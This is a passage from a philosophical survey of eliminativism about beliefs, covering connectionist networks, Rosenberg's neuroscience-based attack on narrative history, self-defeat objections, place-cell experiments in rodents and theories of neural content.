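2. Each string set the values of sixteen input units. Four "hidden" units each multiplied these values by the strengths of their connections, added up the results together with a fixed number called a bias, and converted the total into a level of activation. A single output unit then did the same with the four hidden units.
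3. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". A learning procedure adjusted the connections and biases until every true sentence produced more than 0.9 and every false one less than 0.1.

The trained network also gave the right output for two sentences that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". No part of the network stores the information that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many connections, each of which contributes to many other answers, so it makes no sense to ask whether the information about dogs played a role in an answer about cats. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but nobody could identify a difference that stored the extra sentence.

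If human memory works like this, nothing in Clouseau's head determines which belief he used. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that beliefs would then have turned out to be as unreal as phlogiston. They do not argue that human memory is like their network. One obvious difference is that Henry can learn where his keys are by being told once, while the network needs retraining to take in a new sentence.

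Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur may be the pattern of activation that the sentence "Dogs have fur" always produces in the network's four hidden units. But this pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, and people keep beliefs for years. The network's tendency to produce the pattern does last, which makes it another candidate. However, the same connections underlie all such tendencies, so one of them cannot be at work while the others are idle. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden code that stored each sentence separately.

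Andy Clark argued that a belief can cause an action without being a separate state. If you see a car crash and call for help, your belief that there was a crash caused the call, because you would not have called without it. You would have called even without your belief that cats have fur, so that belief was not a cause. Stich replies with the Clouseau example in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train was not a cause.

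The Clouseau example is a problem for Bogdan and Egan, who deny that folk psychology describes the mind's inner workings. When we wonder which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion, we seem to be asking about an inner process. But the network doesn't show how that process works in people. That requires evidence from brains, which one eliminativist thinks neuroscientists have already found.

### Rosenberg's argument from the brain

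In his 2018 book *How History Gets Things Wrong*, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg attacks narrative history, which explains events by what people believed and wanted. Narrative historians try to work out why Hitler declared war on the United States, what the Kaiser was thinking in 1914, or what the French diplomat Talleyrand was really after. Rosenberg thinks that all their answers are wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

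1. Narrative historians explain what people did by their beliefs and desires.
2. Such an explanation can be correct only if there are facts about the content of those beliefs and desires.
3. The mind is the brain, so these would have to be facts about content in the brain.
4. Neuroscientists have shown that the brain contains no content at any level of organization, from single neurons to the largest networks.
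5. Therefore nobody has beliefs or desires, and explanations that mention them are false, although they can be useful.

Rosenberg thinks everyday explanations are false for the same reason. He told the interviewer Richard Marshall that folk psychology has the virtues of the phlogiston theory and fewer than Ptolemaic astronomy. Ptolemy's followers put the Earth at the centre of the universe, yet for about a thousand years they made useful predictions with a system of circles upon circles, called epicycles. Rosenberg thinks our ancestors on the African savannah could similarly use folk psychology to predict what a few people nearby would do in the next hour or so, but that it fails when historians apply it to many people over long periods.

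The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. In *How History Gets Things Wrong*, a Time column that summarizes the book, Rosenberg bases this premise on discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 2000 and 2014. Eric Kandel worked out the molecular basis of memory, and John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser found cells that track where a rat is. All these cells send the same kind of electrical signal, and what the rat does depends only on which cells fire and where their signals go. Rosenberg infers that the signals are not about anything. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) extends the conclusion to people, arguing that human brains consist of the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement.

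He also has an argument that does not depend on rats. IBM's computer Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and people could predict its answers by treating it as if it had beliefs. Rosenberg draws the following lesson:

1. The states of Watson's circuits have content only because people interpret them.
2. If brain states got their content in the same way, someone would have to interpret them.
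3. That interpreter's brain states would also need content, so someone else would have to interpret those, and so on forever.
4. The only way to stop this regress is to deny that brain states have content.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of only some history. A history of the First World War also covers alliances, armies and industry. Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth (2020), in *The End of Histories?*, add that historians often start from an outcome that nobody intended, such as the decline of the Roman Empire, and work back to its causes. They conclude that narrative history need not assume that beliefs and desires are real. Their argument protects much historical writing, but it does not help a biographer explain why Talleyrand changed sides.

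The second and third premises together require the facts that make an explanation true to be in someone's brain. But we usually establish historical facts without looking there. Whether Talleyrand betrayed Napoleon depends on the office he held, what he owed his government and what he told the Austrians, and nobody could discover these things by examining his neurons. The same may be true of what he believed, if having a belief consists in how a whole person acts rather than in having a particular internal state.

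The physicist Sean Carroll made a related point when he interviewed Rosenberg in *Alex Rosenberg on Naturalism, History, and Theory of Mind*. We can truly say that there is a chair in the room without mentioning atoms, so perhaps we can truly say what someone believes without mentioning neurons. Rosenberg replied that a statement is true or false, never "true at a level of description", and that the physical facts fix all the others. But Carroll agrees with the second claim. The arrangement of the atoms settles whether there is a chair, and it might also settle what people believe. Rosenberg needs a separate reason to think that it does not, and he relies on the fourth premise for that.

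Neuroscientists have reached no consensus that the brain lacks content. Many of them describe brain states as representations, and Rosenberg's references include "Grid Cells and Cortical Representation", by the Mosers and colleagues. He says that neuroscientists have redefined the word so that it no longer implies content. Even if he is right about the word, the Nobel laureates discovered how certain cells behave, and the claim that these cells have no content is his interpretation. The similarity of the signals is poor evidence for that claim, since a book can be about Napoleon even if all its letters are printed in the same ink.

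Rosenberg would answer that a book, like Watson, has content only because people interpret it. But his regress starts only if interpretation is the only source of content. Some philosophers say that a brain state gets its content from what that kind of state evolved to do, so nobody has to interpret it. Rosenberg told Carroll that there are "knock-down objections" to this approach, and that no piece of matter could be about another just because of its own physical organization. Carroll replied that nobody needs to claim this, since a stop sign is about stopping because of how drivers behave around such signs. To defend his premise, Rosenberg would have to rule out every relation that might give a brain state its content, and the regress does not do that.

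Watson does show that we can successfully predict something even if it has no beliefs of the kind literal realists have in mind. The success of folk psychology is therefore not conclusive evidence for such beliefs.

Rosenberg also supports his conclusion with the record of historians, who still disagree about what caused the First World War. By his count, the German army invaded France at the same place four times in 75 years, and historians' explanations of each invasion did not help anyone foresee the next. Carroll asked how we could tell whether historians had told the wrong stories about motives or all such stories are wrong. Rosenberg answered that scientists improve their theories after failed predictions, while historians are no better at prediction than Homer was. But wars depend on accidents and many people's choices, so they would be hard to predict even if everyone involved had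 beliefs. Historians also disagree when documents are missing or unreliable.

Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth argue that if Rosenberg is right, much of what he wants to explain does not exist. Copernicus's successors had no need to explain why planets sometimes reverse direction, because on the new theory they only appear to. Similarly, if nobody has purposes, there was no Congress of Vienna, because a congress is a meeting held for a purpose. Yet Rosenberg proposes to explain why peace held in Europe after the Congress using evolutionary game theory, and why there are juries by the need to settle conflicts peacefully. If he is right about purposes, he first has to describe the things he wants to explain without referring to purposes.

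Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth make a further criticism that is less convincing. Rosenberg blames narrative history for moral catastrophes, and they reply that stories that identify no real causes cannot cause anything. But a story that is wrong about causes can still have effects, just as false rumours about a neighbouring country can help to start a war.

### Does eliminativism defeat itself?

Many philosophers think that eliminativists refute themselves as soon as they state their view. Churchland sets out the objection in this way:

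1. A statement is meaningful only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate.
2. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions.
3. So if eliminativism is true, the statement of eliminativism is meaningless.
4. A meaningless statement is not true, so eliminativism is not true.

Churchland replies that the first step is a theory of meaning that takes folk psychology for granted. An eliminativist can reject that theory along with the rest. He illustrates the mistake with a parallel he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that living things differ from dead ones because they contain a vital spirit. If someone had denied that vital spirit exists, a defender could have answered that a person without it would be dead, and that a dead person's words mean nothing. This answer fails because it assumes the theory in dispute.

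This reply answers the objection as Churchland states it, but eliminativists still have to explain, without mentioning beliefs, what makes a sentence meaningful. Biologists eventually gave a similar explanation of what makes things alive without mentioning vital spirit. Churchland only speculates about how eliminativists might explain meaning.

In *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, van Woudenberg (2020) criticizes Rosenberg, whose book seems to express a belief that there are no beliefs and a desire that readers stop trusting narrative history. Van Woudenberg considers two answers Rosenberg might give. Rosenberg could say that he only talks as if he had beliefs, because ordinary language gives him no alternative. Van Woudenberg replies that Rosenberg must still be thinking, and that thinking is always about something. Rosenberg could also compare his words to a ladder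 that he kicks away after climbing it. Van Woudenberg replies that anyone who writes a book must have beliefs and desires.

Both replies assume that thoughts have content. Rosenberg agrees that people have thoughts, but says that these are neural processes without content. He can say the same about whatever went on in his brain while he wrote the book.

Rosenberg has a harder problem than Churchland. Churchland mainly rejects propositional attitudes, and the neuroscience he imagines still lets sentences carry information about a speaker's brain. Rosenberg told Carroll that at the basic level there is no content, meaning or representation anywhere, only a useful way of talking. If so, the sentence "brains contain no content" is not about brains, so it cannot describe them correctly. Neither can the neuroscience papers he cites as evidence. An eliminativist who denies only beliefs can look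 for a new theory of meaning, but Rosenberg denies that there is any meaning for such a theory to explain.

The problem also affects the history that Rosenberg wants to keep. He accepts that historians can establish that feudalism came before the Reformation, but as van Woudenberg points out, they could not have told him this if nothing they wrote was about feudalism.

Rosenberg called the self-defeat objection both a "cheap shot" and a "serious issue" in his conversation with Carroll. He said he wrote the book partly to make the case against narrative history without having to answer the objection. In 2022 he listed it among three serious issues that eliminativists still had to deal with. The objection does not prove that brain states have content, because someone could accept everything Rosenberg says about neurons and conclude that content lies elsewhere, for example in how people use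 language together. But if his argument is sound, its premises are not true in the ordinary sense, and he needs to say in what other sense we should accept them.

Van Woudenberg also accuses Rosenberg of inconsistency, because Rosenberg says that we can go on using folk psychology in everyday life but should stop believing narrative histories, although he thinks the same false theory underlies both. This combination is easier to defend. Sailors can steer by the stars as if the sky turned around the Earth, and an astronomer can approve of this without accepting that a turning sky explains why the stars move. Rosenberg can likewise approve of using folk psychology to predict what a neighbour will do without accepting it as an explanation of why Talleyrand did what he did.

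### Phlogiston or planets?

Rosenberg compares folk psychology to both the phlogiston theory and Ptolemaic astronomy, but these theories failed in different ways. Chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist, whereas astronomers gave up Ptolemy's epicycles but not the planets. As Ramsey and colleagues point out, Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about planets that did exist. So even if folk psychology is false, beliefs, like the planets, might be real but different from what people supposed.

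Ramsey and colleagues find no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. They suggest asking whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to what the old theory described, and they admit that the answer is a matter of judgement.

A year later Stich, one of the three, decided that the problem was worse than that. Eliminativists argue from the claim that folk psychology says many false things about beliefs to the claim that there are no beliefs. Stich noticed that this step needs a theory of reference, a theory of what makes a word pick out something in the world. The two main candidates give opposite results:

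- A simple description theory is a stricter version of Lewis's method: "belief" refers to nothing unless something fits all or almost all of what folk psychology says about beliefs. But every theory contains some mistakes, so if a few were enough to show that the things it describes do not exist, probably nothing we now believe in exists.
- On a causal-historical theory, people first attach a word to something and then pass it on, and the word keeps referring to that thing however wrong they are about it. William Lycan used this idea to argue that "belief" refers to some inner state that psychologists have yet to understand. But then it is hard to see how anyone could show that beliefs do not exist. By the same reasoning, phlogiston might exist after all, as the gas we now call oxygen.

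In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon suggested that the right theory lies somewhere between these two, but by 1991 Stich doubted that there was a right theory for such cases. Philosophers test theories of reference against their intuitions. For example, if someone really survived for three days inside a great fish, but the biblical story grew out of tall tales about a different man, most of us feel that "Jonah" refers to the man the tales were about. Stich thinks that these intuitions come from an unspoken folk theory of reference, which may not cover unusual cases.

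Stich suggests a thought experiment in which we take a theory we accept, imagine scientists replacing its claims one at a time with very different ones, and ask at each step whether its main term still refers to anything. He reports that most people eventually have no clear intuition. If he is right, then the worse folk psychology turns out to be, the less likely "Do beliefs exist?" is to have a definite answer. Without a definite answer, eliminativism would be neither true nor false.

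Stich admits that he does not have the data to prove this, and some cases count against him. The theories of phlogiston and witchcraft were seriously mistaken, and hardly anyone hesitates to say that phlogiston and witches do not exist. So people do sometimes have intuitions about whether the terms of a failed theory refer to anything, although they may have none about "belief".

He also argues that a definite answer would not matter much. Reference is one of many possible ways to match words with things, and it stands out only because it fits our intuitions. Even if "belief" refers to nothing, some slightly different relation would connect the word to states people really have.

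Whether witches existed mattered to the accused because it bore on whether anyone had ruined a harvest by magic, and a court could have investigated that without a theory of reference. We can likewise test the claims of folk psychology one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues identified one that could be false, that each belief is a separate state, but they had no evidence from human brains. Rosenberg denies that any brain state has content, but the findings he cites do not establish this. Nobody has given a good reason to doubt that people like Maxi usually look for things where they last saw them.

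## Do brain states have content, and could some of them be beliefs?

Rosenberg's main evidence that brains contain no content comes from cells that track where a rat is. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who argues that brains contain representations, takes some of his most detailed examples from the same cells. The two largely agree about what the cells do but disagree about what it takes for a brain state to have content.

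### Cells that track a rat's position

In 1970 John O'Keefe and his student Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, while rats moved freely. As Nautilus' *The Surprising Relativism of the Brain's GPS* recounts, some neurons, called place cells, became more active only when the rat was in a particular location. One might fire in a corner of a box and another beside the opposite wall. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later proposed that place cells together form a "cognitive map" of the animal's surroundings.

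Researchers later found other cells that could contribute to such a map. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a certain way. Grid cells, which the Mosers' laboratory discovered in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many locations that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Moser (2014) attributes firing patterns in this area largely to the circuit itself rather than to signals from the senses. Moser, Moser and McNaughton, in *Spatial representation in the hippocampal formation*, add that cells in this network respond to place whatever the animal is doing, so the cells probably do not merely react to a particular sight or accompany a particular movement. The Nobel citation, quoted in Burgess's *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2014), calls these cells "a positioning system in the brain".

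Rosenberg accepts these discoveries but denies that the rat has a map. He thinks the neuroscientist has one, because someone who knows which cells go with which places can tell from the firings where a rat is without looking at it. In an essay for Duke Science & Society, *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?*, he writes, "Experimenters decode firing patterns. Rats don't." In his view, the firings simply drive what the rat does.

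He is right that rats do not read their own neurons. If content required a reader, the rat would need one inside it, and his regress of interpreters would begin. But on most theories of neural content, content depends on whether the match between cells and places helps to explain how the rat gets where it is going. Neuroscientists can investigate this by changing the cells' activity.

### Making a mouse lick in the wrong place

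Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. The mice had been genetically modified so that cells in the hippocampus glowed when active and fired in response to light. The experiment went as follows:

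1. The researchers imaged about 600 neurons per session and found that about 140 of them were place cells.
2. They picked out the cells that fired in the reward zone, or those that fired near the start of the track.
3. Each time the mouse crossed a point near the middle of the track, they activated one of these groups with light for a second.

When the researchers activated the reward-zone cells, the mice licked more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. When the researchers activated the start-zone cells, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than in sessions where the reward-zone cells were activated. Activating a larger number of cells that were not place cells had neither effect.

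These mistakes match what the cells normally track. In the first case, the mice behaved as if they had already arrived, and in the second, as if they still had some way to go. But the reward-zone cells are normally active while a mouse is slowing down and licking, so training might have linked them to licking directly. The stimulation also changed the activity of other place cells and probably activated some cells outside the imaged layer, so the 15 cells may not have produced the effect alone.

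In an earlier study that Robinson and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated a reward pathway whenever a particular place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animal was more likely to visit the place associated with that cell. This also suggests that the cells affect where animals go, although the stimulation could have rewarded activity elsewhere in the brain at the same moment.

Animals can navigate by means other than place cells. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) found that animals could take new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. Animals can also learn to head for a landmark, or to set off in a particular direction from a starting point. *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* (2024) notes that surprisingly little is known about how information from the hippocampus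 leads to action.

Rosenberg can accept all of this, since he already holds that neural firings drive behaviour. The experiments show that place cells have effects, but whether the cells also have content depends on what content requires.

### What content requires beyond correlation

Correlation with something in the world is not enough to give a brain state content. Beliefs can be mistaken, so an account of content has to explain how a state can be wrong, and correlation alone does not explain this. The number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age, but a tree that fails to form a ring in a drought year has not made a mistake about its age. A state also correlates with many things at once, and correlation alone does not determine which of them it represents. A place cell's firing, for example, correlates with the rat's location but also with the rat's distance from the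 laboratory door.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, quotes three conditions that the philosophers Thomson and Piccinini set for a sensory representation:

- The signal carries information about something outside the system.
- A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states.
- The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

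Place cells clearly meet the first two conditions, and the mouse experiment is evidence that they meet the third. To explain how a state can be in error, many philosophers add that it must have a function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because only pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart that does not pump is therefore malfunctioning, while one that pumps silently is not. In *When Naturalisms Collide*, Hochstein traces current accounts of neural content to Ruth Millikan, who started from an organism's evolutionary history, and Fred Dretske, who started from information.

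Shea published one of the most detailed recent accounts in 2018. As Rosenberg summarizes it, a brain state has content if it plays the right part in a process that reliably produces some outcome. Applied to the mouse, the account runs roughly like this:

1. The mouse fairly reliably gets sugar water.
2. It does so because of a process that natural selection, learning or a contribution to survival has made stable. In this case it is learning.
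3. The process uses internal states, the firing of the reward-zone cells, that correlate with being in the reward zone.
4. This correlation helps to explain the mouse's success. Firing that leads to licking brings sugar water because the cells usually fire in the right place.

The firing then has roughly the content that the mouse is in the reward zone. When the light makes the cells fire halfway along the track, that content is false. The mouse's training determined what the firing is for, so the content would be false even if nobody were there to interpret it, and Rosenberg's regress does not start.

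On Shea's account, a state can also have content because its structure corresponds to something in the environment, as a map's does. Rosenberg objects that the neurons are not laid out like the space they are supposed to represent. But the match can be between relations, which Drayson calls second-order resemblance. Rosenberg himself reports that the brain stores sequences of firing compressed about a hundredfold, sometimes in reverse, and that scientists can use such patterns to predict which path a rat will choose. If cells for successive places fire in succession, their order matches the order of places along a route. A brain that relied on this order to choose a path would use it much as a traveller uses a map.

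The map can be distorted and still be a map. Yasinski, in *Memories Can Distort the Brain's GPS*, describes two studies in rats which found that reward influences grid cells. But resemblance alone is not enough for content. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, points out that if it were, everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. Requiring that the resemblance also be used excludes this, because nobody navigates using the resemblance between their own hippocampus and someone else's.

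It is harder to say exactly what the content is. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded from place cells in rats in a maze and found that the cells fired more strongly when the animal faced in particular directions. As a group, the cells' preferred directions converged on the goal and shifted when the researchers moved it. The content might therefore be "I am here", "the goal is that way" or an instruction to go there, whereas a belief seems to have a more definite content.

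Rosenberg accepts Shea's account as a description of how neuroscientists use the word "representation", but denies that such states have content in the sense that matters. Shea sets aside four features of people's mental states: consciousness, justification, a role in giving reasons to others, and a structure like that of a sentence. Rosenberg treats this as an admission that neural representations do nothing to support the view that people have beliefs. Neural representations do not show that beliefs exist, but Rosenberg's argument against narrative history relied on the stronger claim that the brain contains no content at any level. A state that can be accurate or inaccurate has some content, even if it is unconscious and nothing like a sentence.

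Our thoughts feel as if they are about things, but this feeling does not refute Rosenberg. Terence Horgan and John Tienson ask readers to listen to the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which at first sound like noise. Once you learn that "to dog" means to follow, you hear them as meaning that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson attribute the change to the thought's content, while Rosenberg attributes it to a different series of mental images. The experience fits both descriptions, so the case for neural content has to rest on what brain states do.

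### Observed, or only posited?

Thomson and Piccinini think this case has already been proved. They say neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, so these representations are as real as neurons. Drayson rejects both parts of the argument.

An electrode records a neuron's activity directly, but not all neural activity represents something, so someone who records a place cell firing still needs a theory of representation to conclude that the firing is about a place. The three conditions above are part of such a theory.

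The argument from manipulation comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. He thought we could believe in electrons without accepting any particular theory of them, because physicists can spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge. Bence Nanay makes a similar case for representations that guide movement, citing experiments in which researchers changed the size or position of objects and people reached for them differently. Drayson replies that these researchers manipulated the objects, not the representations. A 1990 experiment comes closer to manipulating representations. Researchers stimulated neurons in monkeys that respond to motion in one direction, and the monkeys made more eye movements in that direction. The mouse experiment is similar. But in both experiments the researchers control how cells fire, and someone who denies that the firing has content can accept every result.

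Drayson does not conclude that neural representations are unreal. Scientists believe in many things they cannot observe, because their best theories require them. The question is whether a theory with representations explains the evidence better than one without. Robinson and colleagues predicted that activating place cells would make mice behave as they normally do in the places those cells track, and the prediction was broadly right. But a learned link between the cells and licking would also explain why the mice licked more. A better test would activate the cells for a place from which the animal had never set out for the goal. If the animal then headed in the direction that would be right from that place, a learned link between cells and movements would be a poor explanation.

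Richmond defends realism in a different way, without saying what a representation is. Someone who found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked would probably treat some of its electrical states as ones and others as zeros, and use logic or arithmetic as a model of the circuits. Neuroscientists do something similar with navigation. A mouse's shortest way home can be calculated from the distances and directions it has travelled, so scientists can use that calculation as a model of the mouse's brain. To call some cells representations of distance is to say which part of the calculation they correspond to. The word "misrepresentation" marks the cases where the brain departs from the model. Scientists can study these cases or set them aside.

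According to Richmond, such explanations can be true, and the neurons and processes they describe are real, even if representations have no special property in common. An ecologist can correctly say that a loss of trees reduced the number of fish, even though biologists cannot define "tree" or "fish".

This is realism about the brain's causes and effects, and an eliminativist could accept it. Rosenberg also thinks talk of content can be useful. Richmond thinks neuroscience can do without content in a stronger sense, but does not deny that brain states have it.

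Hochstein distinguishes the question of whether successful theories in neuroscience mention representations from the question of whether the brain contains physical states whose content we could explain by their causes or evolutionary history. A yes to the first does not guarantee a yes to the second, since physicists successfully use the idea of an ideal gas although no such gas exists. Hochstein nevertheless argues that we cannot pursue either question without assuming answers to the other. The second question matters more for literal realism, which requires beliefs to be inner states.

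### From a sense of place to a language of thought

Even if a rat's place cells have content, they are very different from Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the cupboard. Maxi can combine this belief with almost anything else he knows. If he hears that his mother has locked the cupboard, he can infer that he needs the key. He could also hope, doubt or deny that the chocolate is in the cupboard.

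Jerry Fodor explained these abilities by proposing that people think in an inner language. Ludwig, in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, summarizes the theory in three claims:

1. Thinking takes place in an internal system of symbols that combine as words do in a sentence.
2. To believe or desire something is to stand in a certain computational relation to a sentence in this system.
3. Each belief is a separate stored sentence that can cause other thoughts.

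On this theory, Maxi's brain contains a symbol for the chocolate and a symbol for the cupboard, joined in a sentence. Whether he believes the sentence or hopes it is true depends on how his mind uses it.

The main argument for the theory is that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that Maxi loves his mother can also think that his mother loves Maxi. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the argument against networks like the one that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built. They said that such a network either contains an inner language or fails to explain why these abilities come together. Some defenders of networks deny that the pattern is a law of thought, and others deny that explaining it requires an inner language.

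Nobody has found these sentences in a brain. Fodor had a second argument, which implies that neuroscientists might never find a single type of brain state for each belief even if the theory is true. Consider money. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer are all money, but they have nothing in common that would interest a physicist. Every payment is a physical event, yet no law of physics corresponds to an economic law about payments. The argument for psychology runs as follows:

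1. The same belief could have a different physical basis in different people, or in different species.
2. A list of all these physical bases would be very long, and its members might have no important physical property in common.
3. So there may be no law about neurons that corresponds to a generalization about beliefs, such as that people do what they believe will get them what they want.
4. The generalization could still be true, and psychologists could test it without waiting for neuroscientists.

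This is what philosophers mean by the autonomy of psychology. It is a good answer to Churchland's complaint that folk psychology does not fit with the other sciences, since economics does not reduce to physics either, and nobody doubts the existence of money for that reason. But an alchemist could also have claimed that alchemy was autonomous. Fodor's argument shows that a psychology of beliefs can be true, but psychologists still have to provide evidence that it is.

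In *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, Hochstein describes the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which social psychologists have used successfully to predict a range of behaviour from people's beliefs and intentions, the norms they perceive and how much control they think they have. Hochstein argues that "belief" is a scientific term in such a theory, whether or not it matches anything in the brain, just as "time" is a scientific term in physics although ordinary people used it first. This supports the autonomy of psychology more than it supports literal realism, because a theory could predict behaviour well from people's beliefs even if those beliefs were not separate inner states.

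### The case for stored beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that beliefs are inner states. They do not expect to find beliefs with a scanner, and call the attempt to match beliefs with brain areas or neural kinds "totally dead". Like Fodor, they think that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation. To explain what makes the relation one of believing, they look to what psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs, whereas Lewis looked to common platitudes.

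Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue, against the dispositionalists, that several findings make sense only if something structured underlies a person's tendencies to act, think and feel.

People told to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of playing cards are faster and more accurate than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups are looking for the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of each person's belief about the task, since only the second group's belief contains negations. But the people in the second group may have been repeating the instruction to themselves in English. If so, the experiment shows that the wording of a rule affects how people use it, not that they store beliefs in an inner language.

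A second argument concerns people who know the same person or thing by two names. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and does not believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. We should expect this if she has two representations of him and doesn't know that they represent the same person. A dispositionalist can say that she tends to treat "Superman" and "Clark Kent" differently, but still has to explain why.

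The most striking evidence is about how beliefs change. In 1959 Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people spend time on a boring task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell others that it was fun. They paid some people $20 for this lie and others $1. Afterwards, those who had received $1 said they liked the task more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result in this way:

1. The people who received $1 believed that they had lied for no good reason.
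2. This suggested that they were bad people, which conflicted with their belief that they were good.
3. The conflict was unpleasant, so they unconsciously removed it by coming to believe that the task had been fun.
4. The people who received $20 had a good enough reason to lie, so they had no conflict to remove.

In this explanation, one belief changes because of the content of the person's other beliefs about themselves. A simpler account would also rely on content, since it would have people infer their opinion from what they did: "I praised it for only a dollar, so I must have liked it." The experiment is therefore better evidence that content affects how people think than that content is stored as sentences.

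Critics also doubt that we store everything we believe. You probably believe that there are fewer than 127 planets in the solar system, but it would be odd if you had stored that sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that you have stored other beliefs, such as that there are eight planets, and infer the rest when you need to. They predict that, other things being equal, people will take longer to judge an inferred claim than a stored one.

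They also think that people store beliefs in separate groups, which can contradict one another. Lewis once believed that a street ran north to south, that a railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three if he did not normally use them together. This might also explain how someone can sincerely deny being prejudiced and still cross the road to avoid a person of another race.

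This flexibility can make the view hard to test. If access to a stored belief can fail in many ways, almost any behaviour fits some arrangement of stored beliefs, unless psychologists specify the arrangement in advance. Schwitzgebel makes a related complaint in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, that people who hold theories of this kind commit themselves to too much about how the mind works and treat a cartoon sketch of it as real. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have good evidence that people's thinking depends on structured inner states, but much less evidence that each ordinary belief is one of them.

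### Neurons that track another person's belief

The neurons that Jamali and colleagues recorded in patients look more promising than place cells, because they seem to track whether Tom's belief about the jar was true or false, which is much more abstract than a location. If these neurons have content, they are evidence against Rosenberg even though Tom is fictional.

These neurons meet the conditions for content less clearly than place cells do. They carry information about Tom's situation, but the only evidence that the brain uses it is a correlation with correct answers. Researchers also have not clearly shown the neurons misrepresenting Tom's belief. If the neurons had consistently represented his true beliefs as false and his false beliefs as true on the trials that the patients got wrong, decoding should have been less accurate than chance on those trials. It was slightly more accurate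 than chance, which looks more like a weak signal than a mistaken one.

Rosenberg has an answer that does not depend on these details. In the Duke Science & Society essay, he accepts that researchers have located a brain region responsible for "mind-reading", but he takes this to be an ability to track what others do, which we share to some extent with other species. He thinks people later combined this ability with language to create the theory of mind, with its talk of beliefs. So he could say that the neurons help a patient predict where Tom will look without representing Tom's belief. The neurons might track only whether Tom saw the jar move.

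That may be true, but it changes the content without removing it. If the brain uses a signal about what Tom saw, and that signal can be wrong, the signal has content. Rosenberg would have to insist that the signal only drives the patient's answer, as he says of the rat. An eliminativist who follows Churchland could more easily reply that the neurons represent something, but not in the form of a proposition that the patient believes.

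Researchers could stimulate these neurons, as Robinson and colleagues did with place cells, to test whether the brain uses the signal. If patients then answered as if Tom had seen the jar move, that would be good evidence of content. But a belief about Tom should also affect what patients do when nobody is asking where he will look. For instance, a patient who wanted to help Tom should no longer see a need to tell him where the jar is.

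## Does the conflict disappear if beliefs are not brain states?

Several philosophers conclude that neuroscience threatens folk psychology only if folk psychology describes inner mechanisms. Suppose people say that Tom believes the jar is on the table, but neuroscientists never find a brain state that is this belief. That would be a problem if the speakers were making a claim about the inside of Tom's head. But they may only be describing how Tom, as a whole person, tends to act and think. The failed search would then not count against what they said, just as failing to find a car's reliability under the bonnet would not show that the car is unreliable.

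The conflict needs three premises:

1. Beliefs are real states inside the head that cause behaviour.
2. If there are such states, they match the categories that neuroscientists use to describe the brain.
3. Neuroscientists find nothing in the brain that matches beliefs.

These cannot all be true, and philosophers differ over which to give up.

| Position | What its defenders reject | What they think beliefs are |
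|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Beliefs are real | Nothing at all |
| Fictionalism | Beliefs are real | Something useful to talk about, like characters in a story |
| Interpretivism and dispositionalism | Beliefs are inner states | Real features of a whole person |
| Fodor's realism | Inner states must match neural categories | Inner states that psychologists can study in their own terms |
| Identity theory | Neuroscientists find no match | Brain states |

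Fodor's position shows that realism about beliefs does not by itself produce the conflict. He takes beliefs to be sentences in the head, but he thinks psychology is autonomous, so he does not expect beliefs to match neural categories. Dewhurst doubts that psychology could be wholly autonomous from neuroscience, and some evidence about the brain would count even against Fodor's view. If human memory worked like the network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built, there would be no separately stored sentences for psychologists to study.

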